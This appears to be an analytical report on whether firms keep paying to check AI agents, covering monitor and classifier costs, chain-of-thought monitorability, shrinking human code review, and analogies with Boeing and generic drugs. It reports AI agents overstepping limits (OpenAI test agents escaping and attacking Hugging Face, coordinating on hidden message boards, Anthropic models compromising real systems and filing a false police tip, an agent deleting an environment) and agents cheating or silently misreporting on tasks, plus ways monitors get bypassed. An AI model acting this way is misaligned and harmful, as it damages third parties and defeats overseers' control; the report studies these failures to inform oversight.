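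A Boeing spokesman said the system had "worked as designed", and it had in the sense that the shortfall triggered more inspection. With 1,200 jobs in the sample, the shortfall was unlikely to be due to chance. But if the sample was representative, mechanics had done about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs wrongly, and Boeing was relying on later checks to find the mistakes. The true number may have been higher, since people tend to take more care when an auditor is watching.

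Boeing never made the job cuts. *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work* (Gates, 2024) attributes this to the union's opposition and to two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. Boeing told Gates that it had reinstated any checks it had removed. By January 2024 it had 20% more quality inspectors for commercial aircraft than in 2019, according to Boeing (2024). The plan was therefore never a real test of whether prevention could replace inspection on that scale.

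### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The official investigation found a cause other than the 2019 plan, which Boeing had abandoned.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to repairs at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023. To let workers replace five damaged rivets next to the door plug, somebody opened the plug, which meant removing the four bolts that stopped it from sliding upward. Nobody created the removal record that Boeing's rules required, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and the inspections to confirm it.

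The next day, when nobody from the specialist door team was on duty, somebody closed the plug without the bolts. Nobody inspected it, because there was no removal record to require an inspection. The day after that, a quality inspector signed off related work by confirming that the recorded steps were complete, without looking at the plane. By then, interior panels covered the plug. Over the following months of flights, it shifted upward by fractions of an inch until it came off.

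The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal procedure. It named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor. Neither conclusion mentions the 2019 plan.

The instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases where the procedure applied. Boeing had substantially revised them 11 times in ten years. The workforce had also become less experienced. After the MAX crashes and then during the pandemic, Boeing cut 737 production from about 52 planes a month to fewer than ten, stopped hiring and lost many long-serving employees. When it increased production again, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% to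 25–30% in a decade.

Financial pressure may have contributed to the accident, but probably by weakening defect prevention rather than inspection. Boeing had more inspectors than in 2019, but fewer of its workers knew when to call one. The evidence on pressure to work quickly is mixed. Several production workers mentioned workplace pressure to investigators, but most did not consider it undue.

Agents can bypass checks in a similar way. A monitor can review only the actions that reach it, so if the payroll company's agent can change a client's record through a connection that keeps no log, hiring more people to read alerts won't catch the change. A reviewer may also confirm that every step is ticked off without looking at the record itself.

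After the accident, Boeing spent more on inspection and prevention. Its staff began approving door plugs before its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could ship the fuselages. They also began inspecting more than 50 other points in Spirit's process. According to the NTSB, Boeing also added inspections at nine critical points in building its planes. Planes on the 737 line may no longer move to the next position until workers finish certain tasks, unless the company has assessed the risk and planned how to manage it. New members of the door team have to do each task ten times under supervision.

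Boeing and Spirit also redesigned the plug. Two extra devices keep it in place even if the bolts are missing, and workers can't install the interior panels until they have engaged both. Removed bolts hang from cords where others can see them. Boeing expected to start using the design on new planes in 2026, once it was certified.

A design like this is a stronger reason to reduce inspections than a fall in recorded defects is, because anyone can confirm that the panels don't fit unless the devices are engaged.

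### What carries over to agents

The condition for replacing a check with prevention largely applies to agents too. The payroll company's agent makes two harmful mistakes per 1,000 tasks, and 0.6 get past its check. If the company drops the check when it switches to a better model, the new model can make no more than 0.6 harmful mistakes per 1,000 tasks without leaving the company worse off. A model that makes half as many mistakes as the old one would be a big improvement, but without the check, one mistake per 1,000 tasks would get through, which is more than before.

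The company has a harder time than a manufacturer knowing whether a new model is good enough. The plants in the survey reduced their defects over three years, and Boeing wanted ten good planes in a row before it returned to sampling. A developer may update an agent every month, and an update can remove some mistakes while adding others. The company could adopt Boeing's approach and check every task after an update until the new version has completed enough tasks in a row without a mistake.

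That proof could cost more than the check. To be 95% confident that the new version makes at most 0.6 mistakes per 1,000 tasks, the company would have to examine about 5,000 tasks and find no mistakes. If a person spends ten minutes on each task, at a cost of $5, the total is $25,000, which would pay for more than 83,000 automated checks at $0.30 each. Keeping the check is therefore cheaper unless the company runs more than about 83,000 tasks between updates. Even a version that made 0.3 mistakes per 1,000 tasks would have a 22% chance of completing all 5,000 without a mistake.

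A developer could test each version once for all its customers, which would cost far less per task. But the results would mainly reflect the tasks in the test, and a model that does well on average might still be bad at a particular task, such as payroll.

Agents also differ from aircraft in how mistakes spread. After the door plug blew out, the FAA ordered inspections of 171 planes of the same model. Every plane examined had all its bolts, because the workers' mistake affected only one plane. Copies of an agent run on the same AI model, so a flaw can appear in any copy that does the same kind of task.

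Suppose an update makes an agent misread a rule about overtime on night shifts, and the rule affects one task in 1,000. A deployer that runs 1,000 tasks a month would see about one mistake and might attribute it to chance. If the developer's customers together run ten million tasks a month, the agent would make about 10,000 such mistakes. A classifier that cannot recognise this mistake might miss all of them, even if its detection rate on earlier mistakes was high.

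Shared flaws are also easier to find and fix. A single deployer that checked 5% of its 1,000 tasks would have only about a 5% chance of seeing one of these mistakes. If the developer could examine a random sample of one task in 1,000 from all its customers, the sample would contain about ten of them. Once it understood the problem, the developer could correct the model or add a test that protected everyone, whereas inspectors had to examine the planes one by one.

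Each deployer's checks are useful to the others if it reports what it finds. But this also gives each deployer a reason to spend less on checking and wait for another to find problems.

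## Whether checking AI agents is getting cheaper

A deployer has less reason to leave the checking to others if its own checks cost almost nothing, and some checks are getting close to that. In about a year, Anthropic cut the overhead of one kind of safety classifier from about 23% of the model's computing to about 1%. But in August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its internal agents took computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

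### Why the two figures differ

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what Claude may and may not help with. It announced the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The new version raises computing costs by roughly 1%.

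*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supports the lower figure. It puts the new system's cost at 3.5% of its predecessor's. The predecessor added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, so the new system would add about 0.8%. The 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a model that is cheaper to run.

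The new classifiers are also harder to get around. Testers trying to break the old system found about 19 serious weaknesses per million attempts, compared with five per million for the new one. The new system's rate is imprecise because it is based on a single success in 198,000 attempts. Still, nothing suggests that Anthropic cut its spending by checking less.

OpenAI, which expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face, has a harder job. Its monitors examine an agent's tool use, its reasoning and the whole sequence of its activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A few sentences are often enough to recognise a request for help making a nerve agent, but a monitor may have to read hours of earlier activity to tell whether an AI agent deleting a folder is tidying up or destroying someone's work.

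The 20% figure is also an average over unusual work. OpenAI required the monitoring for training and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools, and said the cost varied substantially between workloads. The Next Web reported that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. Monitoring a deployer's agents might cost more than 20%, or much less.

Both companies start with the same kind of cheap detector, so most of the difference probably comes from what happens after it flags something.

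### How tiered checking works

As a model generates each token, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers that it would normally discard. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. A high total means the text resembles the harmful examples in the probe's training data. Anthropic averages the score over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger the probe.

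The probe needs little computation because it reuses work the model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. On its alignment blog, Anthropic estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen everything for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

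When the probe's score passes a threshold, Anthropic's system sends the conversation to a separate classifier and combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of conversations and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. OpenAI's system has more tiers, ending with OpenAI staff.

For three tiers, the average cost per task is

c₁ + e₁ × c₂ + e₁ × e₂ × c₃

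Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of checking one task at each tier. The first tier escalates a share e₁ of all tasks, and the second escalates a share e₂ of the tasks it receives.

With two tiers, the formula reproduces Anthropic's published results. In an intermediate version of the system, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first tier made up 77% of that average, which matches the published figure. Replacing the first classifier with a nearly free probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces the average to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, which also matches the paper.

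False alarms account for most of the remaining cost. In Anthropic's system, the probe escalated about 110 conversations to the second classifier for every one that the system flagged for refusal. About 99% of the second classifier's work was therefore on conversations that it cleared.

The same thing happens in an invented example with three tiers. The payroll company runs 10,000 tasks, and its agent makes a harmful mistake in 20 of them. The detector costs $0.001 per task. An automated investigation costs $0.60, which is 40% of the cost of the task's own computing, and a human review costs $5.

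The detector flags 90% of the tasks with mistakes and 5% of the others, so it flags 18 real problems and 499 false alarms. Investigating them costs $310. The investigator sends 90% of the real problems and 4% of the false alarms to a person, who reviews about 16 real problems and 20 false alarms at a cost of $181. With $10 for the detector, the total is $501, or about five cents a task. Investigating every task would cost $6,000 before any human review. Without false alarms, the total would be $102.

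The company can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector then misses more mistakes.

| Detector's threshold | Mistakes flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Total cost | Mistakes caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | $1,704 | 17.1 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | $501 | 16.2 |
| High | 60% | 1% | $151 | 10.8 |

If each missed mistake costs the company $250, the medium threshold is best. It catches 5.4 more mistakes than the high threshold for an extra $350, or about $65 each. Moving from the medium to the low threshold would cost more than $1,300 for each extra mistake caught.

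If the company's loss per mistake fell below $65, it would save money by choosing the high threshold. It wouldn't drop the check altogether until its loss fell below about $14. Between those figures, nearly half of the mistakes would get through while the detector still ran on every token of every task, so a client would find the erosion very hard to see.

Longer sessions are more likely to produce false alarms. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% in a session with 25 checked actions and 63% in a session with 250. If a single false alarm triggered an investigation costing 40% as much as the session, investigations would add about 4% to the cost of the short sessions and 25% to the cost of the long ones. This may partly explain why OpenAI's monitoring costs so much more than Anthropic's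 screening.

A developer can also reduce the work lost to each false alarm. When the classifier blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way to continue. It asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore leads to a single retry. The classifier's second stage also reads almost the same text as the first, so the server can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

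### Paying for reasoning that a monitor can follow

A monitor catches more when an agent writes out its reasoning before acting. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict something about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding test. In most of the paper's tests, the score is the share of positive cases the monitor spots multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears, so random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

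For OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers also trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be easier to monitor and nearly as capable, but it would use more compute overall. The paper calls both the extra compute and the slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once and did not account for the longer wait for an answer.

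The payroll company would pay this tax on every task. If longer reasoning raised the computing cost from $1.50 to $1.80, the extra $0.30 would equal the cost of the company's monitor, and the longer reasoning would improve safety only if a monitor read it. A firm under price pressure could save money by telling the agent to reason less. The monitor would still run on every task, and it would cost less because it would have less to read, but it would probably catch fewer mistakes.

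A firm could limit the added cost to suspicious cases by questioning an agent after it finishes, and only when a cheap detector has flagged something. Guan and colleagues asked an agent questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning behind its reply. This improved monitoring, especially when the agent had originally reasoned briefly, though the results are preliminary.

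Monitoring may also become harder. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, examines how well today's oversight would work as models become more capable and what could weaken it. If oversight does weaken, a firm may have to spend more on monitoring to catch the same share of failures.

### Human review at twice the output

Cheaper computing does not make a reviewer's time cheaper. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, and the company did not limit their spending on AI tools. The average developer produced 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026.

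The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It filled much of the gap with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

People carefully reviewed about as much code as before. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment. The percentages and the growth in volume together imply that about nine times as many pull requests received no human review.

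The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. An undiscovered security hole, for example, would not lead to a reversal.

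The fall in human review would count as erosion if the automated reviewers caught less than people had, but the study did not measure this. Price competition probably did not cause the fall, because the company was willing to spend freely on AI but ran short of reviewers' time. A firm that also had to save money would have even more reason to replace human review with automated review.

Other evidence suggests that this shortage is common. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites research in which autonomous agents increased commits (saved code changes) by 180% but software releases by only 30%. It also cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes for the average time a developer spends getting their own change through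 review.

### Choosing what a person has to read

A company can reduce human review more safely if it knows which results are likely to be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%. It tested four models on six kinds of document work in finance, such as extracting a fund's terms or checking whether accounts balance.

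Ahuja tested three versions of each tool. The first gave only its answers. The second also cited its sources and rated its confidence, so that a reviewer could start with the least confident answers and stop at a chosen confidence level. The third also checked its own work against the source. Ahuja set the stopping level using half the cases and tested it on the other half, since a real company can't know in advance where the errors will be.

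| Setup | Output a person must review | Average time per run | Setups that stayed within the 1% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 9.7 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| Sources and confidence | 49% | 11.9 seconds | 17 of 20 |
| Sources, confidence and self-check | 44% | 22.1 seconds | 16 of 20 |

The plain tool needed full review because its answers gave a reviewer no basis for skipping any. Asking for sources and confidence halved the reviewing and added about two seconds of running time. The self-check nearly doubled the running time again but saved little more reviewing. It did not make the answers more accurate either, which fits the earlier evidence that models are poor at finding their own mistakes.

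This was a small study by one independent researcher, and its documents were tidier than many real ones. The confidence ratings were only weakly informative, and almost useless on summaries of real filings. In three of the 20 setups with sources and confidence ratings, a company that skipped half the review would have exceeded its error limit without knowing it.

### Which checks are still worth cutting

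Automated code review costs less than an engineer's time but is expensive compared with writing the code with AI. Spending on Claude Code at He and colleagues' company reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Anthropic's code review service costs $15–25 per review, so using it on every pull request would roughly double that spending. Cheaper reviews are available, but they can miss far more bugs, as the tests by Paina and colleagues showed.

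The payroll example shows roughly how much the temptation to cut back on checking varies. By the earlier break-even rule, each check is worth its cost only if a mistake costs the company at least the amount in the last column. The agent makes two mistakes per 1,000 tasks, and each check catches 70% of them, except tiered monitoring, which catches 81%.

| Check | Cost per task | Loss per mistake at which it pays for itself |
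|---|---|---|
| A check costing 1% of the task's computing | $0.015 | $11 |
| Tiered monitoring at the medium threshold | $0.05 | $31 |
| A check costing 20% of the task's computing | $0.30 | $214 |
| Ten minutes of a person's time | $5 | $3,571 |

Detectors that reuse the model's own computation are becoming so cheap that it isn't worth removing them unless failures cost the firm very little. Developers may spend some of the savings on better detection. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more information about the agent's surroundings. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The bigger danger is that a firm will raise the threshold for flagging or ignore what the detectors flag.

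Investigating whole agent sessions still costs enough that a firm in a price war might be tempted to skip it. If computing prices halved, a $0.30 monitor would cost $0.15. The payroll company would then keep it even with no future profit to protect, because it would prevent $0.21 of direct losses per task. But the monitor would still add 20% to the computing bill, so a rival that skipped it could undercut the company by the same percentage as before. If the company used the cheaper computing to give its agent longer tasks, the monitor's cost per task could rise again.

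Cutting human review would save the most money, and firms are already doing it. Some of those cuts are sensible, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. A ten-minute review of a routine payroll correction would pay for itself only if a mistake cost the company at least $3,571, and few mistakes would. But if the agent made mistakes in 2% of changes to the bank account that receives someone's salary, the same review would pay for itself if each mistake cost $357.

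## Whether firms pay for their agents' failures and buyers can see the checks

Whether the payroll company keeps a check depends on what a mistake costs it, and so far that cost has been an assumption. Several real failures from the past year give some evidence about who bears the loss. Public accounts of them are detailed enough to show who was harmed, who noticed, and what the firm behind the agent then did about its checks.

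### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test in July 2026, they did much of their damage to Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face shut them out after two days and reported the attack to law enforcement. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company did not know who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

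Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the incident first and had to do the emergency work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the harm to OpenAI's own research but mentions no payment to Hugging Face.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found a message board there too, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents caused an outage in the service they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the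 next day. A better detector would not have helped, because the June alert was accurate and staff investigated it.

A different kind of monitor, one that reads the models' reasoning, might have warned staff before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already used such monitors in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques after it knew what to look for. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not necessarily have interfered with that measurement.

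OpenAI also found that the reviewer it offers to Codex customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Customers could use a check that OpenAI's own test agents lacked, as one would expect if firms check most carefully where a failure would lose them sales.

After the attack, OpenAI paid for much more checking, including monitoring that it estimated adds a 20% overhead. It also moved staff to security and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called "significant cost and delays".

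OpenAI's restrictions on its newest models probably caused more delay than idle computing. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on these models for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra models to more secure environments because of their hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing it allocated to those models fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the freed computing. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. A restriction like this wastes little computing but can delay a firm by weeks, which hurts more when rivals are close behind.

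Outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did, but not how well the new checks work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so the evidence that the new monitoring works still comes from OpenAI.

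### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described the environment as an offline simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic said it notified everyone affected.

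Anthropic also added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed failures on ordinary websites. On 18 July, it had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide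 tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

The tip did little direct harm because it never reached an investigator. But the delay shows how hard it can be for a victim to discover a failure. Hugging Face was watching its own servers, while the police had no particular reason to suspect that a tip came from an AI model. In this case v, the chance in the earlier formula that customers learn of a failure, depended almost entirely on whether Anthropic looked for the failure and reported it.

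Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which is meant to prevent the behaviour rather than check for it. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

Companies don't always disclose their agents' failures. In early September, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed it (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Outsiders can study only the failures that a victim noticed or a company chose to reveal, and companies probably respond more generously to those than to failures nobody else knows about.

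### Amazon's sign-off rule

Amazon both develops and deploys AI agents, and it loses sales when its online shop goes down. In March 2026, the shop's managers called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. An internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors and said that safeguards for new uses of AI were "not yet fully established". Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. These details come from a Financial Times report quoted in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026).

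Amazon's cloud business had a separate failure in December 2025. Engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and the agent deleted the environment to recreate it. Customers couldn't use a tool for calculating their costs for the next 13 hours.

The shop's outages fit the view that firms keep checks because failures cost more than the checks do. The company that chose how much to check bore a large part of the loss and knew about it almost at once. Its managers then added one of the most expensive kinds of check, one that uses senior engineers' time.

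The sign-off may catch less than it appears to. A senior engineer with a long queue is tempted to approve work without reading it closely, as some Claude Code users do with prompts. The queue will grow if junior engineers use AI more, which Orosz reports large technology companies are pressing them to do. A manager at Meta said that managers there now consider how many tokens each engineer uses when judging performance.

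Orosz also describes a case in which Anthropic appears to have put speed first. Claude's website was deleting the first words that users typed while the page loaded, and apparently nobody at Anthropic had noticed. Anthropic fixed the fault within three days once Orosz's complaint had spread online. Orosz thinks that moving fast with tolerable quality makes business sense for a company growing so quickly, because it can repair faults after launch. Deming would probably have agreed in this case, since losing a few words does little harm and the fault is cheap to repair, but leaving faults to be fixed after launch would be dangerous when nobody can undo them.

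### What these cases say about other firms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each added checks or restrictions at their own expense after a failure, much as Boeing added inspectors after its accidents. This counts against the prediction that competition will simply remove checks. But the companies acted after the damage was done, and OpenAI acted after its staff had already seen warnings.

All three could also afford it, since each can raise or spend very large sums, whereas the manufacturers whose recalls rose were short of cash. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of how they would act on much thinner margins, and even weaker evidence of how a reseller already on such margins would act. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's new checks apply to the companies' own training and tests, so the payroll company's agent is no better monitored than before.

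A small deployer's failures rarely make the news. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has published 3,607 complaints about AI agents, gathered from public posts written mostly by the agents' users.

| Harm | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| No real damage | 40.7% |
| Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
| Significant cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |
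| No rating | 0.7% |

Nobody has verified these reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. They also give no failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks succeeded. They are most useful for showing how unevenly harm is spread, which would make it hard for a small firm to estimate what its failures cost.

Suppose a recoverable loss costs a deployer $20, a significant one $500 and an irreversible one $20,000. With the mix in the table, the average failure costs about $760, and irreversible losses account for nearly 90% of that. But a deployer that has seen only 20 failures has about a 50% chance of having seen no irreversible ones, in which case it would estimate the average at about $100. The $0.30 check in the payroll example breaks even at $214 per mistake, so this deployer would drop it, even though the check was worth more than three times its cost. A deployer could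 make this error without a price war, but a price war would give it a reason to look for such savings.

Evidence that deployers have cut checks on their agents tends to come from single firms. For example, human review fell at the company studied by He and colleagues because reviewers lacked time, not because the company lacked money. One company can't show how common such cuts are. To find out, researchers would have to ask a random sample of deployers what share of their agents' tasks they monitor, who reads the alerts, and how both have changed as prices fell. Surveys by companies that sell monitoring are a poor substitute, because alarming answers help those companies sell it.

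### Generic drugs

Makers of generic drugs have long competed on price, while buyers have had little information about the drugs' quality. A hospital can't tell from a vial whether the factory maintains its equipment. In 2018, members of Congress asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to investigate why so many drugs were in short supply, and the FDA set up a task force with other agencies.

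FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. Most were old and cheap, with a median of almost 35 years on the market and a median price of $8.73 per injection, pill or capsule. The breakdown in FDA's *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality* implies that quality problems set off about 62% of shortages, compared with 12% for unexpected demand and 5% for natural disasters.

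The task force blamed three economic causes: old generics earn too little for companies to invest in making them, complicated supply chains and approvals make lost production slow to replace, and the market does not reward "mature" quality management.

Every factory that makes drugs for the United States has to meet minimum manufacturing standards. A factory with mature quality management goes further, using statistics to control its processes and planning ahead to keep supplying the drug. But buyers have little information about which factory made a drug or how well that factory is run, so they can't pay more for drugs from better factories or avoid those from worse ones. The task force concluded that manufacturers are therefore more likely to save money on quality, which eventually leads to breakdowns and shortages.

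Some contracts make the problem worse by letting a group purchasing organisation, which buys on behalf of many hospitals, leave as soon as a rival offers a lower price. If better maintenance adds 50 cents to the cost of an $11 injection, the manufacturer that pays for it can lose the contract to one that doesn't, and the hospitals may not notice any difference until deliveries stop. Some contracts also have weak penalties for failing to deliver.

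This is close to the market that Klein and Leffler described, in which the price is too low to include the premium that deters sellers from cutting quality. Regulators inspected these factories, but the minimum standard gave companies no reason to exceed it. Minimum standards for agents could have the same limitation.

George Ball, Rachna Shah and Kaitlin Wowak found that drugs facing more competition had more recalls for manufacturing faults. For *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (2018), they compared recalls with the competition each product faced, which they measured using the FDA's list of approved drugs. According to Notre Dame Business' *CHEAPER DRUGS AT WHAT COST?*, their data covered 939 recalls by 64 firms from 2002 to 2014.

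That study is more relevant to AI agents than the studies of indebted manufacturers, because it measures competition itself. But it found only an association, so competition may not be the cause. Like those studies, it counted recalls rather than inspections, so it doesn't show what the firms cut.

Not knowing where drugs are made has made it hard both to study their quality and to buy good ones. Ball (2025) told a US Senate committee that it is nearly impossible to study why a drug is bad without this information. Buyers of automated code review face a similar obstacle when a seller, such as GitHub, does not disclose which model reviews the code.

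The task force proposed a rating system for factories' quality management, so that a manufacturer could use a good score to justify a higher price. This would give buyers the missing information, but it would help only if they were willing to pay more for a better score.

Clark (2026) told the same Senate committee about a case in which independent chemical testing of drugs reached effectively the same conclusion as an official investigation, in weeks instead of years. Such tests can expose a bad batch, but they can't show whether a factory that makes good pills today has neglected a machine that will fail next year.

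### What a public tracker can measure

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes independent test results for AI models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, it asked an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

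A buyer who consults the tracker does not have to rely on a developer's description of its own model. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and it publishes the results for free. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to developers, which gives it a motive to be lenient, though a weaker one than New York's garages had.

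The results are precise enough to separate good models from bad ones, but not to rank the good ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That range clearly separates it from Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models cheated more than the leaders but were among the best at resisting prompt injection.

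Measured cheating also depends on how closely the tester checks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests. One found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, checked 1,518 runs individually and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful ones when the models had no instruction against it. The audits covered different runs and counted cheating differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but such a wide gap is a reason to compare models only within one tester's results.

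The tracker gives deployers choosing a model some of the information that drug buyers lacked. Developers who prevent cheating could benefit, because deployers can switch to models that cheat less. But a deployer's customers care about the mistakes that reach them, and those depend on how the deployer sets up the agent and checks its work.

Two deployers could buy the same model and get very different behaviour before either had checked anything, because the set-up alone can make a large difference. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instruction not to cheat cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT.

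Their checks can then widen the gap or reverse it. The table uses the tracker's cheating rates and assumes, unrealistically, that they would be the same in four deployers' work. The detection rates are invented.

| Deployer | Model's cheating rate | Detection rate of the deployer's checks | Cheated tasks that reach clients, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8% | No checks | 8 |
| B | 4.1% | 90% | 4 |
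| C | 4.1% | 60% | 16 |
| D | 50.9% | 90% | 51 |

A client who relied on the tracker would prefer deployer A to deployer B, although B lets through half as many cheated tasks. The client would also see no difference between B and C, which use the same model, although C lets through four times as many cheated tasks as B. If B cut its checks to C's level to save money, its public score would stay the same. The tracker is useful for judging deployer D, whose clients are worse off than A's despite its strong checks.

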